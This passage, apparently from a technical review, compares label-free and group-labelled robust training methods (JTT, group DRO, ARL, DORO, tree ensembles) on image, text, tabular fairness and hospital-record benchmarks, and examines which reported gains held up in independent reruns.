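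Contrary to the general pattern, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing other researchers' evidence that the best mix for MultiNLI contains more majority than minority examples. The fixed total number of pairs may also contribute. At a ratio of 1.0, half of the pairs contain a negation word, compared with 7% in the original data, so fewer pairs remain for learning the rest of the task. In a separate experiment, reweighting the loss to balance MultiNLI's groups made worst-group accuracy collapse during training. Hill and colleagues attribute the collapse to excessive weight on noisy minority examples.

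The Waterbirds part of the sweep probably uses very little data. If the sweep keeps the total number of images constant up to a ratio of 1.0, that total cannot exceed four times the size of the smallest group, or 224 of the 4,795 training images. A ratio of 0.05 would then leave about five images in each minority group. The sweep also has no group DRO results, so it shows how much group balance matters but not what share of the gap a label-free method closes at each ratio.

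### Strengthening the correlation step by step

Error-based methods should work best when the correlation is neither too weak nor too strong. If it is too weak, the first model learns the real features, as EIIL's did on digits with few wrong labels. Its errors are then hard or mislabelled examples from every group. If the correlation is perfect, the training data contains no counterexamples to show which feature to use.

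Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation in a dataset with five classes of digits and five colours. They gave a growing share of the training digits the colour associated with their class and coloured the test digits at random. As the share rose, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell, and its features came to carry more information about colour than about the digit. At high correlations, JTT did better than ERM and its features kept more information about the digit. This supports the view that JTT needs a shortcut strong enough to cause errors, but the experiment did not include group DRO.

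A sweep with group DRO comes from Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*. They resampled Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI so that the attribute matched the class in 50% to 95% of the training examples, and tested on data without the correlation. For MultiNLI, they reduced the task to contradiction or no contradiction and used two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence as the spurious feature. They fine-tuned a network by ERM on each version, then applied every method to the last layer only. These are the worst-group accuracies, averaged over five runs:

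| | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: JTT | 86.0 | 86.3 | 80.3 | 74.9 | 62.7 |
| Waterbirds: group balancing | 87.3 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.4 |
| Waterbirds: group DRO | 86.9 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 85.9 | 85.1 |
| CelebA: JTT | 72.6 | 72.0 | 68.1 | 63.4 | 50.2 |
| CelebA: group balancing | 80.9 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 77.9 | 76.2 |
| CelebA: group DRO | 80.7 | 80.2 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 69.4 |
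| MultiNLI: JTT | 79.0 | 75.8 | 67.2 | 55.2 | not tested |
| MultiNLI: group balancing | 82.7 | 77.9 | 73.9 | 68.8 | not tested |
| MultiNLI: group DRO | 81.4 | 76.4 | 71.1 | 64.0 | not tested |

JTT falls further behind group DRO as the correlation gets stronger. On Waterbirds, the gap grows from 0.9 points at a correlation of 50% to 22.4 points at 95%. On CelebA it grows from 8.2 to 19.2 points, and on MultiNLI from 2.4 to 8.7 points at 90%.

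CelebA also allows a rough comparison with ERM. At 50%, all four groups are the same size, so group balancing is the same as ordinary training. It reaches 80.9%, so JTT lowers the score by about 8 points when there is no correlation to correct. At 80%, ERM scored 67.8% in another experiment in the same paper, so JTT's 68.1% closes only 4% of the gap to group DRO. The classes in this version are balanced at every level, so class balancing would not improve ERM. JTT's weak result here fits the earlier evidence that much of its benefit on the standard CelebA dataset comes from correcting the class imbalance.

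But JTT was at a disadvantage in this sweep. Holstege and colleagues chose the settings at the 90% level and kept them for all the other levels. They gave misclassified Waterbirds images 5 times the usual weight, compared with 100 times in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. They also trained their image networks for 50 or 100 epochs without early stopping, so the networks may have memorized many of the exceptions that JTT needs to find. The table is better evidence for the direction of the trend than for how well a carefully tuned JTT would do.

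Label-free training can work even when the correlation is extreme. Zhang and colleagues showed this with CnC on a set of digits in which 99.5% had their usual colour. Colour is very easy to learn, and ERM followed it almost completely. If a first model departs from this shortcut in only 0.1% of its predictions, the 0.5% of digits with an unusual colour make up about 83% of its errors. The result therefore depends as much on how closely the first model follows the shortcut as on how rare the exceptions are.

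### Separating size from strength

Holstege and colleagues kept the training sets at a fixed size, so minority groups shrank as the correlation grew. In CelebA, each of the two minority groups fell from 1,125 images to about 113. In MultiNLI, each minority group fell from 12,500 pairs to 2,500 at 90%. Comparing the methods and datasets helps separate the effect of group size from that of correlation strength.

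Group balancing lost 14 points on MultiNLI, although 2,500 pairs remained in each minority group, but under 5 points on CelebA with only 113 images left. A shortage of minority examples is therefore unlikely to explain the drop on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning the text network mixes the spurious feature with the features needed for the task, so that a new last layer could not fully separate them even with perfect group labels.

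On Waterbirds, group balancing lost less than a point as the correlation rose from 50% to 95%. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest lost 12.4 points, from 87.9% to 75.4%. Both methods use the same minority images and balance the groups equally, so the extra loss must come from discarding majority images. Those images still help a model learn what the birds look like, even though their backgrounds are misleading.

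Random variation between runs also affects these figures. On CelebA at 50%, the lowest of group balancing's four group averages was 82.7%, but its worst-group accuracy was 80.9%. Worst-group accuracy is lower because it averages the minimum from each run, and different groups came last in different runs. This matters most when the groups are about equally hard, which is where the correlation is weakest.

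On an artificial dataset in the same paper, the usual ranking reverses as the correlation between the two features rises. Group DRO led JTT by 80.5% to 77.3% at a correlation of 0.5, but JTT led by 72.3% to 68.4% at 0.9. The group labels in this dataset are noisy indications of the underlying spurious feature, so balancing the labelled groups only partly removes the correlation between the features themselves, which is absent from the test data. Group labels therefore help less when they record the spurious feature imperfectly.

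### How easily a network learns the attribute

Correlation strength and group size still leave out how easy the spurious feature is to learn. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, proposed a statistic, K, that takes this into account. They train one model by ERM and another with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size, then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels of the worst test group:

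K = log [ P(labels | inputs, reweighted model) / P(labels | inputs, ERM model) ]

K measures how much easier the worst group becomes to predict when the shortcut is discouraged, so a K near zero means little difference. If K is an average per example, as its size suggests, CelebA's value of 2.39 means the reweighted model typically gives the correct label about 11 times the probability that ERM gives it. For Waterbirds, with a K of 1.32, the factor is a little under 4.

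The usual measure of a spurious correlation is mutual information, which depends only on how often classes and attributes occur together:

I(Y; A) = the sum over all classes y and attributes a of P(y, a) × log [ P(y, a) / (P(y) × P(a)) ]

The mutual information between the label and the spurious attribute, calculated from the training counts with natural logarithms, is 0.37 for Waterbirds, 0.06 for CelebA and 0.03 for MultiNLI. By this measure, the correlation in Waterbirds is about six times as strong as the one in CelebA, yet CelebA has the higher K.

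Bell and colleagues built two datasets with exactly as many examples in each group as Waterbirds, so all three have the same mutual information. Citybirds replaces the land and water backgrounds with urban and rural ones, and its K is also 1.32. The other dataset contains animals and plants photographed in Asia or Europe. Its K is only 0.22, because the continent is hard to recognise in a photograph. A linear classifier on a pretrained network's features could not identify the continent better than chance, so a network gains little from the continent's correlation with the label.

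Adding noise to the images has a similar effect. Noise in the Waterbirds backgrounds lowered K because it made the shortcut harder to use. Noise over the birds raised K because it made the real task harder and the shortcut easier by comparison. Mutual information stayed the same in both cases. K also rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA.

The table sets K beside group DRO's lead over ERM in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, in points of worst-group accuracy.

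| | Type of data | K | Group DRO's lead over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | images | 2.39 | 31.4 |
| CheXpert | images | 1.35 | 32.8 |
| Waterbirds | images | 1.32 | 9.5 |
| MetaShift | images | 0.18 | 3.5 |
| NICO++ | images | −0.47 | 2.8 |
| CivilComments | text | 1.00 | 7.4 |
| MultiNLI | text | −0.15 | 9.6 |

Among the image datasets, a higher K generally goes with a larger gap, but K does not show how much of that gap requires group labels to close. CelebA and CheXpert have similar gaps, yet the best label-free method in that benchmark closed only about half of CelebA's, while class resampling closed almost all of CheXpert's. Reweighting by group also corrects class imbalance, so K can be high even if the main problem is a rare class and not a shortcut.

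The text datasets need a separate comparison because K depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues used a different one for text. K is slightly negative on MultiNLI, meaning that reweighting made the worst group a little harder to predict, even though group DRO gains 9.6 points there. Idrissi and colleagues likewise found that group resampling helped much less than group DRO on MultiNLI. A low K is therefore a poor reason to give up on group labels. Calculating K also requires those labels, and K became less reliable when Bell and colleagues randomly changed some of them.

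## Is there a gap to close on tabular fairness tasks?

Label-free training has an obvious use in decisions about people. US rules generally forbid lenders from asking applicants about their race, religion or sex but still require them to lend fairly, as Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*. The data for these decisions usually come in a table, with a row for each person and columns such as age, education and occupation.

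In Waterbirds, a group combines a class with an attribute, but in the tabular studies below, a group is a demographic category alone, such as Black women, and contains people of both classes. This leaves less for group DRO to correct. If a model has race and sex among its inputs and is flexible enough to treat each group separately, it can minimize each group's loss without affecting the others. The best predictions for a group then don't depend on the group's weight, so group labels can help only when there is too little data or model capacity. A Waterbirds model can't treat the groups separately, because a bird's group depends on its class, which the model has to predict.

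The groups also differ in their base rates, meaning the share of people who have the outcome. If 5% of one group and 40% of another have a high income, a model that always predicts a low income is correct for 95% of the first group and 60% of the second. Accuracy is lower in the second group because its outcomes are more varied, and a better training method may not be able to raise it much.

Finally, a label-free method needs the other columns and the class labels to carry some information about the groups. Lahoti and colleagues tested this by training a linear model to predict race and sex from them. It predicted race correctly for 90% of people in Adult (US census records), 94% in LSAC (law students) and 61% in COMPAS (criminal defendants in Florida). For sex, the figures were 84%, 58% and 78%. The high figures for race may mean little, since always predicting "white" would also be right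 90% of the time in a dataset with nine white people for every Black person.

### Seventeen types of model on eight datasets

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, compared robust training with the models people normally use for tabular data. They trained 17 types of model on eight datasets, with more than 340,000 configurations in total. Each dataset has two binary attributes, which make four groups.

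| | Records | What the model predicts | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 499,350 | income above $56,000 | race, sex |
| ACS Public Coverage | 341,487 | public health insurance | race, sex |
| BRFSS (US health survey) | 175,745 | diabetes | race, sex |
| LARC (university records) | 169,032 | course grade above the median | minority status, sex |
| Adult | 48,845 | income above $50,000 | race, sex |
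| COMPAS | 7,215 | reoffending within two years | race, sex |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | high violent crime in a community | race, income level |
| German Credit | 1,000 | credit risk | age, sex |

Seven of the model types use robust training. Besides group DRO and CVaR DRO, they include χ² DRO, which also emphasizes high-loss examples but limits how far the weights overall can move from equality. They also include two versions of DORO, which ignores the examples with the very highest losses because they may be outliers. Another label-free method, maximum weighted loss discrepancy (MWLD), adds a penalty for variation in the loss across examples. All seven use the same kind of neural network as the ERM baseline, so differences between them should come from the training objective.

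Four of the other types are tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. Each tree predicts by applying a series of tests to the columns, such as whether a person is over 40. In GBM, XGBoost and LightGBM, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, while a random forest grows its trees independently. Gardner and colleagues trained these ensembles for average performance only, with no correction for groups.

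The table gives each method's best worst-group accuracy under any settings, in percent. The DORO column shows the better of DORO's two versions, and a dash means there is no result.

| | ERM network | CVaR DRO | χ² DRO | DORO | MWLD | Group DRO | LightGBM | Group DRO minus ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 79.1 | 58.2 | 64.1 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 78.3 | 79.8 | −0.8 |
| ACS Public Coverage | 73.8 | 67.2 | 68.3 | – | 73.9 | 71.8 | 74.5 | −2.0 |
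| BRFSS | 85.4 | 85.7 | 86.3 | – | 85.9 | 85.5 | 87.0 | +0.1 |
| LARC | 72.1 | 49.2 | 61.0 | – | 72.8 | 70.2 | 73.9 | −1.9 |
| Adult | 81.4 | 71.2 | 70.7 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 | −0.7 |
| COMPAS | 71.5 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 71.8 | 72.9 | 68.2 | 71.8 | −3.3 |
| Communities and Crime | 78.7 | 80.3 | 78.9 | 83.6 | 82.0 | 81.6 | 83.6 | +2.9 |
| German Credit | 75.0 | 76.2 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 77.4 | 78.9 | 84.2 | +3.9 |

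Group DRO beats the ERM network on only three of the eight datasets, and none of the three is good evidence of an advantage. On BRFSS its lead is a tenth of a point. The German Credit test set has 100 people in four groups, so a lead of 3.9 points is about one person in a group of average size. The lead on Communities and Crime is one or two communities. Group DRO does worst on COMPAS, but that dataset is also small, and the deficit is about six people. The losses on ACS Income, ACS Public Coverage and LARC are harder to dismiss because their test groups average at least 14,000 people.

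Picking each method's best score should have favoured group DRO, which had more chances of a lucky result because its search covered 1,620 settings and the ERM network's only 405.

Group DRO beats the two standard label-free forms of DRO, CVaR DRO and χ² DRO, on most datasets. It leads CVaR DRO by 21.0 points on LARC, 20.1 on ACS Income, 9.5 on Adult, 7.6 on COMPAS, 4.6 on ACS Public Coverage, 2.7 on German Credit and 1.3 on Communities and Crime, and trails it by 0.2 on BRFSS. It leads χ² DRO by 14.2 points on ACS Income, 10.0 on Adult, 9.2 on LARC, 3.5 on ACS Public Coverage, 2.7 on Communities and Crime and 0.6 on COMPAS, ties with it on German Credit, and trails it by 0.8 on BRFSS. But group DRO leads because the two label-free methods do far worse than ordinary training. On LARC, for example, CVaR DRO is right about fewer than half of the people in its worst group.

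Outliers are a plausible cause. Two people with the same entries in every column can have different incomes, so the highest losses in a table often come from people whose outcomes no model could predict. DORO, which discards the most extreme losses, scores 20.6 points higher than CVaR DRO on ACS Income and 9.8 points higher on Adult. The comparison is confounded because Gardner and colleagues took the two methods from different codebases and searched different settings. They also tried worst fractions only up to 0.6 for CVaR DRO, so their search could not select ERM, which corresponds to a fraction of 1.

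DORO scores higher than group DRO on all five datasets where it has a result, and MWLD scores higher on seven of eight. MWLD is also the only robust method that beats the ERM network on every dataset, although by less than a point on the four largest. MWLD was tuned over 15 times as many settings as the ERM network, which could explain part of those small leads.

BRFSS is unusual because CVaR DRO does not collapse there. Every model type with a result has a best overall accuracy between 89.5% and 90.1%, possibly because nearly every model predicts "no diabetes" for nearly everyone. In that case, accuracy would barely distinguish them.

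### Tree ensembles as the baseline

On every dataset, LightGBM beats the ERM network, and it beats group DRO by 1.5 to 5.3 points. XGBoost is close behind LightGBM. On three of the four largest datasets (ACS Income, ACS Public Coverage and LARC), XGBoost was significantly better than both group DRO and χ² DRO in overall and worst-group accuracy (the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap).

Few methods beat the best tree ensemble on any dataset. Gardner and colleagues name DORO on Adult and a fairness method on Communities and Crime as exceptions, but in their table of best scores the exceptions are the fairness method on Adult (84.5% against 83.7%) and MWLD on COMPAS (72.9% against 71.8%). Both leads are small compared with the uncertainty from the size of the test groups.

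Comparing that fairness method with plain GBM gives another estimate of how much group labels help. The method trains GBM trees under a constraint that makes predictions or error rates similar across groups, so it needs group labels. It gained between 0 and 1.8 points of worst-group accuracy over plain GBM on seven datasets and 10.5 points on the tiny German Credit dataset, though it had ten times as many settings to choose from. LightGBM, which used no group labels, matched or beat the fairness method on every dataset except Adult.

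Trees also need less tuning, at least on large datasets. With its default settings, XGBoost reached 79.7% on ACS Income, 73.5% on ACS Public Coverage, 83.4% on Adult and 72.8% on LARC, each above group DRO's best score after tuning. It did worse than tuned group DRO on the other four datasets, including German Credit, where it scored only 55%. The full tuning search on ACS Income took one day on a CPU for XGBoost and 58 days on a GPU for χ² DRO.

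Tuning without group labels is much less of a problem on tabular data than on CelebA. Overall and worst-group accuracy had a median correlation of 0.87 across all datasets and methods, so a model chosen for overall accuracy usually had good worst-group accuracy too. Choosing by CVaR loss was riskier, though it seems a natural score for a robust method. It significantly lowered worst-group accuracy for χ² DRO and group DRO but hardly changed it for XGBoost.

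Gardner and colleagues do not know why trees do so well on the worst group, but they think it likely follows from trees' accuracy on tabular data in general. The results do not prove that group DRO cannot work on such data. The standard DRO algorithms need a model whose output changes smoothly with its parameters, which rules out trees, so the study compares a robust objective on a weaker model with an ordinary objective on a stronger one. Resampling the data to balance the groups would work with trees, but the study did not include it.

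### Adversarial reweighting

Lahoti and colleagues report better results for a label-free method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL). ARL trains a classifier against a second model, which uses each person's features and class to give more weight to the kinds of people for whom the classifier has a high loss. They removed race and sex from the data. They tuned every method for overall performance, except in one run of label-free DRO that followed Hashimoto and colleagues' original tuning procedure.

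The table gives the lowest AUC of any demographic group, averaged over ten runs. AUC, also called AUROC, is a threshold-free measure of ranking. The group-labelled methods include inverse probability weighting, which makes every group count equally, and MinDiff, which is meant to equalize false positive rates. There is no group DRO result, and the closest equivalent is a version of ARL in which the second model receives only the person's group as input, so it can only shift weight between known groups.

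| | Group labels in training | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| Label-free DRO, original tuning | no | 0.843 | 0.638 | 0.572 |
| Label-free DRO, tuned for overall AUC | no | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| ARL | no | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |
| Weighting by group | yes | 0.876 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Weighting by group and class | yes | 0.877 | 0.784 | 0.678 |
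| MinDiff | yes | 0.835 | 0.805 | 0.645 |
| ARL with groups | yes | 0.875 | 0.799 | 0.675 |
| ARL with groups and classes | yes | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.681 |

ARL improves on ERM by 0.014 on Adult and 0.008 on LSAC, but does worse by 0.016 on COMPAS. It beats label-free DRO on all three datasets, but so does ERM on LSAC and COMPAS. Group labels add little, since giving them to ARL along with the classes raises the score over ERM by at most 0.015.

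The largest gain in the paper is for Black women, the smallest group in Adult, whose AUC rises from 0.875 to 0.942. Class imbalance probably explains much of it. Only 23% of the people in Adult have a high income, and ARL gave high weights to all of them, even those the classifier already got right. Weighting by group alone raised the AUC for Black women only to 0.883, while weighting by group and class raised it to 0.932. Lahoti and colleagues did not test plain class balancing, so it's unclear how much ARL improves on it.

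They attribute the COMPAS result partly to noisy labels and partly to the difficulty of inferring race. To test the effect of noise, they flipped a growing share of the class labels in Adult. With label-free DRO set to protect groups of at least 20% of the data, it and ARL performed about equally well until a fifth of the labels were wrong, after which DRO deteriorated sharply. ARL also lost accuracy, since it too cannot distinguish a wrong label from a person the model serves poorly.

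One NeurIPS (2020) reviewer found it surprising and worrying that race should be hard to infer in COMPAS, given that racial bias affects both criminal records and arrests. If ARL cannot detect race there, it may miss the groups that matter in many other applications. The meta-reviewer called a clear explanation critically important because so many researchers use COMPAS as a benchmark. In the published paper, Lahoti and colleagues say that the demographic signals in COMPAS seem too weak to predict the groups well, and that they did not study the matter formally. TomFrederik's *Reproducibility Project* re-implements ARL in PyTorch and includes a notebook for rerunning the experiments.

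### Hospital records

Group labels may not help at all with medical records. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests five forms of DRO, all with group labels, on five prediction tasks. Three tasks use the records of 212,140 Stanford patients to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least a week, or readmission within 30 days. The other two predict death in intensive care, using the MIMIC-III and eICU databases. The groups are defined by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time.

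Base rates cause trouble for group DRO here. Among the Stanford patients, 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. Consider a model that knows nothing about a patient except the death rate in their age group. With death rate p, its average loss in the group is

−p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

which comes to 0.171 for the older patients and 0.037 for the younger ones. Group DRO therefore concentrates on the older patients even if the model has nothing more to learn about them. One of the five forms corrects for this by subtracting the baseline from each group's loss. Another chooses the group weights by AUC, two adjust for group size, and the last is group DRO without any adjustment.

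Hardly any of these methods beat ERM trained on all patients together. The gains that Pfohl and colleagues report for DRO are all in calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk, and occur on two of the five tasks. For deaths among the Stanford patients, DRO's only improvement was slightly better calibration for patients aged 75 to 89. When the groups were age bands, DRO made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients. The form that subtracts the baseline worsened them least, which fits the account above. For long stays, some forms of DRO improved overall calibration but not the loss. On readmission, no method improved on ERM, and on the two intensive-care tasks ERM did best overall and in every group.

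Simpler uses of the group labels did not help much more, though they typically did better than DRO. Training a separate model for each group, or drawing equally from every group, sometimes improved calibration. Choosing the settings by the worst group's AUC raised overall AUC on the Stanford death task by about 0.007 but did not raise the worst group's AUC. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving predictions for a particular group may require more data about it or better measurements.

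Pfohl and colleagues may have put their DRO models at a disadvantage by reusing the network size, learning rate and dropout rate that had worked best for ERM. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO on images needed much stronger regularization than ERM normally uses. Pfohl and colleagues also note that they mostly trained large models on large datasets, and that benefits might appear with smaller ones or with more extreme imbalance.

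How much group DRO helps depends heavily on how groups are defined. In MIMICNotes, by contrast, a dataset from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, groups combine gender with the outcome, so patients who died are in separate groups from those who survived. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 48 points, mostly by predicting death more often rather than by ranking patients better. That kind of gain disappears when groups contain both outcomes and the measure is AUC, one of the three measures Pfohl and colleagues used.

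### Dividing by a gap near zero

The share of the gap closed is meaningful only when group DRO is clearly better than ERM. On ACS Income, group DRO is 0.8 points below the ERM network, so the gap is negative. As a result, CVaR DRO scores about +2,600% after losing 20.9 points, while MWLD scores −38% after gaining 0.3. On BRFSS, the gap is only 0.1 points, so χ² DRO closes 900% of it by gaining 0.9 points.

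Using another method with group labels as the reference instead of group DRO doesn't solve the problem. The table applies the same formula to ARL's results, but uses the lowest group AUC instead of worst-group accuracy and four possible reference methods instead of group DRO.

| Reference method | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by group | 156% | −44% | −320% |
| Weighting by group and class | 140% | −133% | −400% |
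| ARL with groups | 175% | 89% | −1,600% |
| ARL with groups and classes | 93% | 73% | −229% |

ARL's scores are the same in every row. On LSAC it improves on ERM, but the result is negative against two of the reference methods because they do worse than ERM. One could accurately report that ARL closes 93% of the gap on Adult and 73% on LSAC. Those percentages resemble the results on Waterbirds and CelebA, but the gaps are 0.015 on Adult and 0.011 on LSAC.

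On data like these, a comparison is more informative if it gives the gain over a well-tuned ordinary model in points, with its uncertainty, and includes a tree ensemble. On the four largest datasets in the study by Gardner and colleagues, MWLD improved on the ERM network's worst-group accuracy by 0.1 to 0.7 points, while LightGBM improved on it by 0.7 to 1.8 points.

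## Which comparisons have held up when others reran them?

Idrissi et al. and Yang et al. both reran ERM, JTT and group DRO on all four image and text benchmarks. The table compares their worst-group accuracies with the original ones from Liu et al., and the third column shows where each result relied on group labels.

| Source | Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
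|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ERM | validation | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 | 61.3 |
| | JTT | validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 | 77.4 |
| | Group DRO | training, validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 | 82.0 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | ERM | validation | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| | JTT | validation | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| | Group DRO | training, validation | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |
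| Yang and colleagues | ERM | validation | 69.1 | 57.6 | 69.5 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| | JTT | validation | 71.0 | 66.0 | 68.4 | 64.3 | 67.4 |
| | ERM | none | 69.1 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 64.1 |
| | JTT | none | 71.2 | 48.3 | 65.1 | 51.0 | 58.9 |
| | Group DRO | training, test set for tuning | 78.6 | 89.0 | 76.0 | 70.6 | 78.6 |

Group DRO held up best, with its three scores within about 2 points of each other on every dataset except Waterbirds. JTT held up much less well. Based on mean accuracies, it closed 78% of the gap between ERM and group DRO in the original paper, but only 9% in the rerun by Idrissi and colleagues. In the rerun by Yang and colleagues, it closed 19% with group labels on the validation set and did worse than ERM without them.

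Results varied most on CelebA. JTT led ERM by 33.9 points in the original paper but trailed it by 4.1 in the first rerun. In the second rerun, JTT led by 8.4 points with validation labels and trailed by 9.3 without them.

JTT's advantage over older label-free methods also shrank. Liu and colleagues found it 10 points ahead of CVaR DRO on average, but Yang and colleagues, tuning with validation group labels, got 67.4% for both methods. Their CVaR DRO scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were within about 2 points of the original ones, so the advantage shrank because JTT scored lower. Learning from Failure held up even less well, falling from 77.2% to 53.0% on CelebA.

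With validation group labels, class resampling scored almost the same on CelebA in both reruns, at 82.9% and 82.2%. Its mean over the four datasets was 2.1 points above JTT's in the first rerun and 4.6 points above it in the second. Most of that lead came from CelebA both times.

### A better ERM or a worse JTT?

JTT's lead over ERM can shrink because ERM improves or because JTT gets worse. The table shows how many points each method's score changed from the original paper to each rerun. All of the results use validation group labels.

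| | ERM, Idrissi and colleagues | JTT, Idrissi and colleagues | ERM, Yang and colleagues | JTT, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +12.9 | −1.1 | −3.5 | −15.7 |
| CelebA | +32.5 | −5.5 | +10.4 | −15.1 |
| MultiNLI | −0.3 | −5.1 | +1.6 | −4.2 |
| CivilComments | +3.9 | −1.5 | +5.8 | −5.0 |
| Mean | +12.3 | −3.3 | +3.6 | −10.0 |

JTT's mean lead over ERM shrank in both reruns, but for nearly opposite reasons. In the first, the lead fell from 16.2 points to 0.6, and ERM's improvement accounts for 79% of the drop. In the second, it fell to 2.6 points, and JTT's own decline accounts for 74%. MultiNLI is the exception in the first rerun, because JTT lost its whole lead there while ERM's score stayed the same.

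The fall in the share of the gap closed is harder to divide between ERM and JTT because ERM's score appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Replacing only the original ERM scores with those of Idrissi and colleagues lowers the share from 78% to 46%, replacing only the JTT scores lowers it to 62%, and replacing both lowers it to 7%. ERM therefore accounts for 32 to 55 points of the fall and JTT for 16 to 39, depending on which is replaced first. With the scores of Yang and colleagues, replacing only ERM's lowers the share to 73%, while replacing only JTT's lowers it to 30%.

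The first rerun weakens the original claim more than the second does. It came close to JTT's published accuracy on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but also found that plain ERM could match JTT on Waterbirds. The second didn't reproduce JTT's accuracy at all, which may be due as much to the rerun as to the method.

### Why the results differ

The original search and the rerun covered different settings. For ERM, Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and ℓ2 penalty on each image dataset. For JTT, they combined the same pairs with several stopping times and upweighting factors, for up to 27 combinations on Waterbirds and 18 on CelebA. The three CelebA pairs did not include a learning rate of 0.0001 with a penalty of 0.1, the combination with which ERM reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy in the rerun by Idrissi and colleagues. The rerun's five best ERM settings on CelebA all used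 that penalty. Its best ERM model on Waterbirds was trained on batches of 4 images, whereas Liu and colleagues fixed the batch size at 64. Idrissi and colleagues report only worst-group accuracy, so it is unclear how much average accuracy these ERM models lost.

Trying 50 random combinations of settings for every method favours methods with few settings. On the image datasets, the grid used by Idrissi and colleagues has 105 combinations for ERM and 1,890 for JTT, so 50 draws cover nearly half of the ERM grid but under 3% of the JTT grid. The JTT grid includes the original JTT settings, but the search probably missed them.

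Yang and colleagues' search could not have found the settings that worked best for JTT in the original paper, which were a learning rate of 0.00001 and a very strong ℓ2 penalty on both image datasets. They ran 16 trials per method, with learning rates of at least 0.0001 on images, and did not vary the ℓ2 penalty. They also trained JTT's first model for at least a fifth of the total steps. On CelebA that is more than two passes through the data, whereas Liu and colleagues had found one pass best. Group DRO faced the same limits on learning rate and penalty on Waterbirds, where its 78.6% is close to the 76.9% that Sagawa and colleagues got without a strong penalty or early stopping.

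The rule for choosing among trained models matters more for JTT than for ERM. When Yang and colleagues selected models by worst-class instead of worst-group accuracy on the validation set, JTT's mean fell by 8.5 points and ERM's by 0.8. On CelebA, selecting by worst-class accuracy gave a JTT model with 95.9% average accuracy and 48.3% worst-group accuracy, almost the same as ERM in the original paper. Selecting with group labels gave a model with 88.1% average accuracy, nearly the same as the original JTT's 88.0%, but its worst-group accuracy was 15 points below the original JTT's.

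Random variation could explain part of that difference. Liu and colleagues give one figure per method without error bars. JTT's standard deviation on CelebA was 7.7 points over five runs in the first rerun and 11.9 over three runs in the second. The original 81.1% is 0.7 standard deviations above the first rerun's mean and 1.3 above the second's, so it could reflect normal variation between runs. Choosing the best of many single runs by validation score also favours lucky runs.

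CivilComments is the only dataset that differs between the papers. The first two papers train on the full set of 269,038 comments. Yang and colleagues use a version with 148,304 entries in 16 groups. Its largest group has 31,282 entries, so it must leave out the 148,186 non-toxic comments that mention no identity. Only 108,121 comments in the full training set mention an identity, so the smaller version probably repeats a comment for each identity it mentions. About 17.5% of its entries are toxic, compared with 11.3% of the full set, which leaves less class imbalance for JTT to correct. Neither version is comparable with the merged four-group version.

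Pretraining does not obviously explain the disagreement, because all three papers used a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and a pretrained BERT for text.

### Stronger pretrained networks

Newer networks are pretrained on far more data than these, so group labels could help them less. Yang and colleagues tested ERM, JTT and DFR, but not group DRO, on networks with different pretraining. DFR is the closest available reference for group DRO because it also needs group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracies for a vision transformer, one type of image network, with group labels available for tuning. The "gap" is DFR's accuracy minus ERM's.

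| Pretraining data | Waterbirds: ERM / JTT / DFR | Gap | CheXpert: ERM / JTT / DFR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million labelled images | 51.2 / 52.6 / 80.4 | 29.2 | 40.4 / 64.5 / 70.1 | 29.7 |
| 14 million labelled images | 69.9 / 73.8 / 87.2 | 17.3 | 47.5 / 69.1 / 69.1 | 21.6 |
| 3.6 billion photographs with hashtags | 82.7 / 81.2 / 87.5 | 4.8 | 48.7 / 67.3 / 72.5 | 23.8 |
| 400 million images with captions | 40.4 / 40.4 / 78.2 | 37.8 | 42.2 / 55.8 / 68.8 | 26.6 |
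| 2.3 billion images with captions | 39.6 / 46.9 / 75.5 | 35.9 | 49.2 / 58.5 / 69.1 | 19.9 |

On Waterbirds, more pretraining on labels or hashtags nearly eliminated the gap, mainly because ERM improved. But the two networks pretrained on captions have the largest gaps in the table, even though they were trained on hundreds of millions of images or more. The amount of data therefore matters less than what the network learned to predict. On CheXpert's X-rays, the gap stayed at about 20 points or more regardless of the pretraining.

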